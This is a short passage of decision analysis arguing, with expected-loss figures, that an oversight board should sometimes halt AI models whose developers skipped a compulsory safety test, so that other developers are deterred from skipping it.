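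The rule for untested models is an exception, because it works only if the board sometimes acts against the formula. If a model has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold and its developers skipped a compulsory test, the expected loss is 0.95 units from halting and 0.45 from continuing. A board that considered only this run would let it continue, and other developers would learn that they could skip the test too. Testing such a model reduces the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.185 units, before the cost of the test. The halt therefore makes up for its extra half unit of loss if it persuades developers to test two other models they would otherwise have left untested. The loss from the halt is smaller if it ends as soon as the developers have run the missing test.
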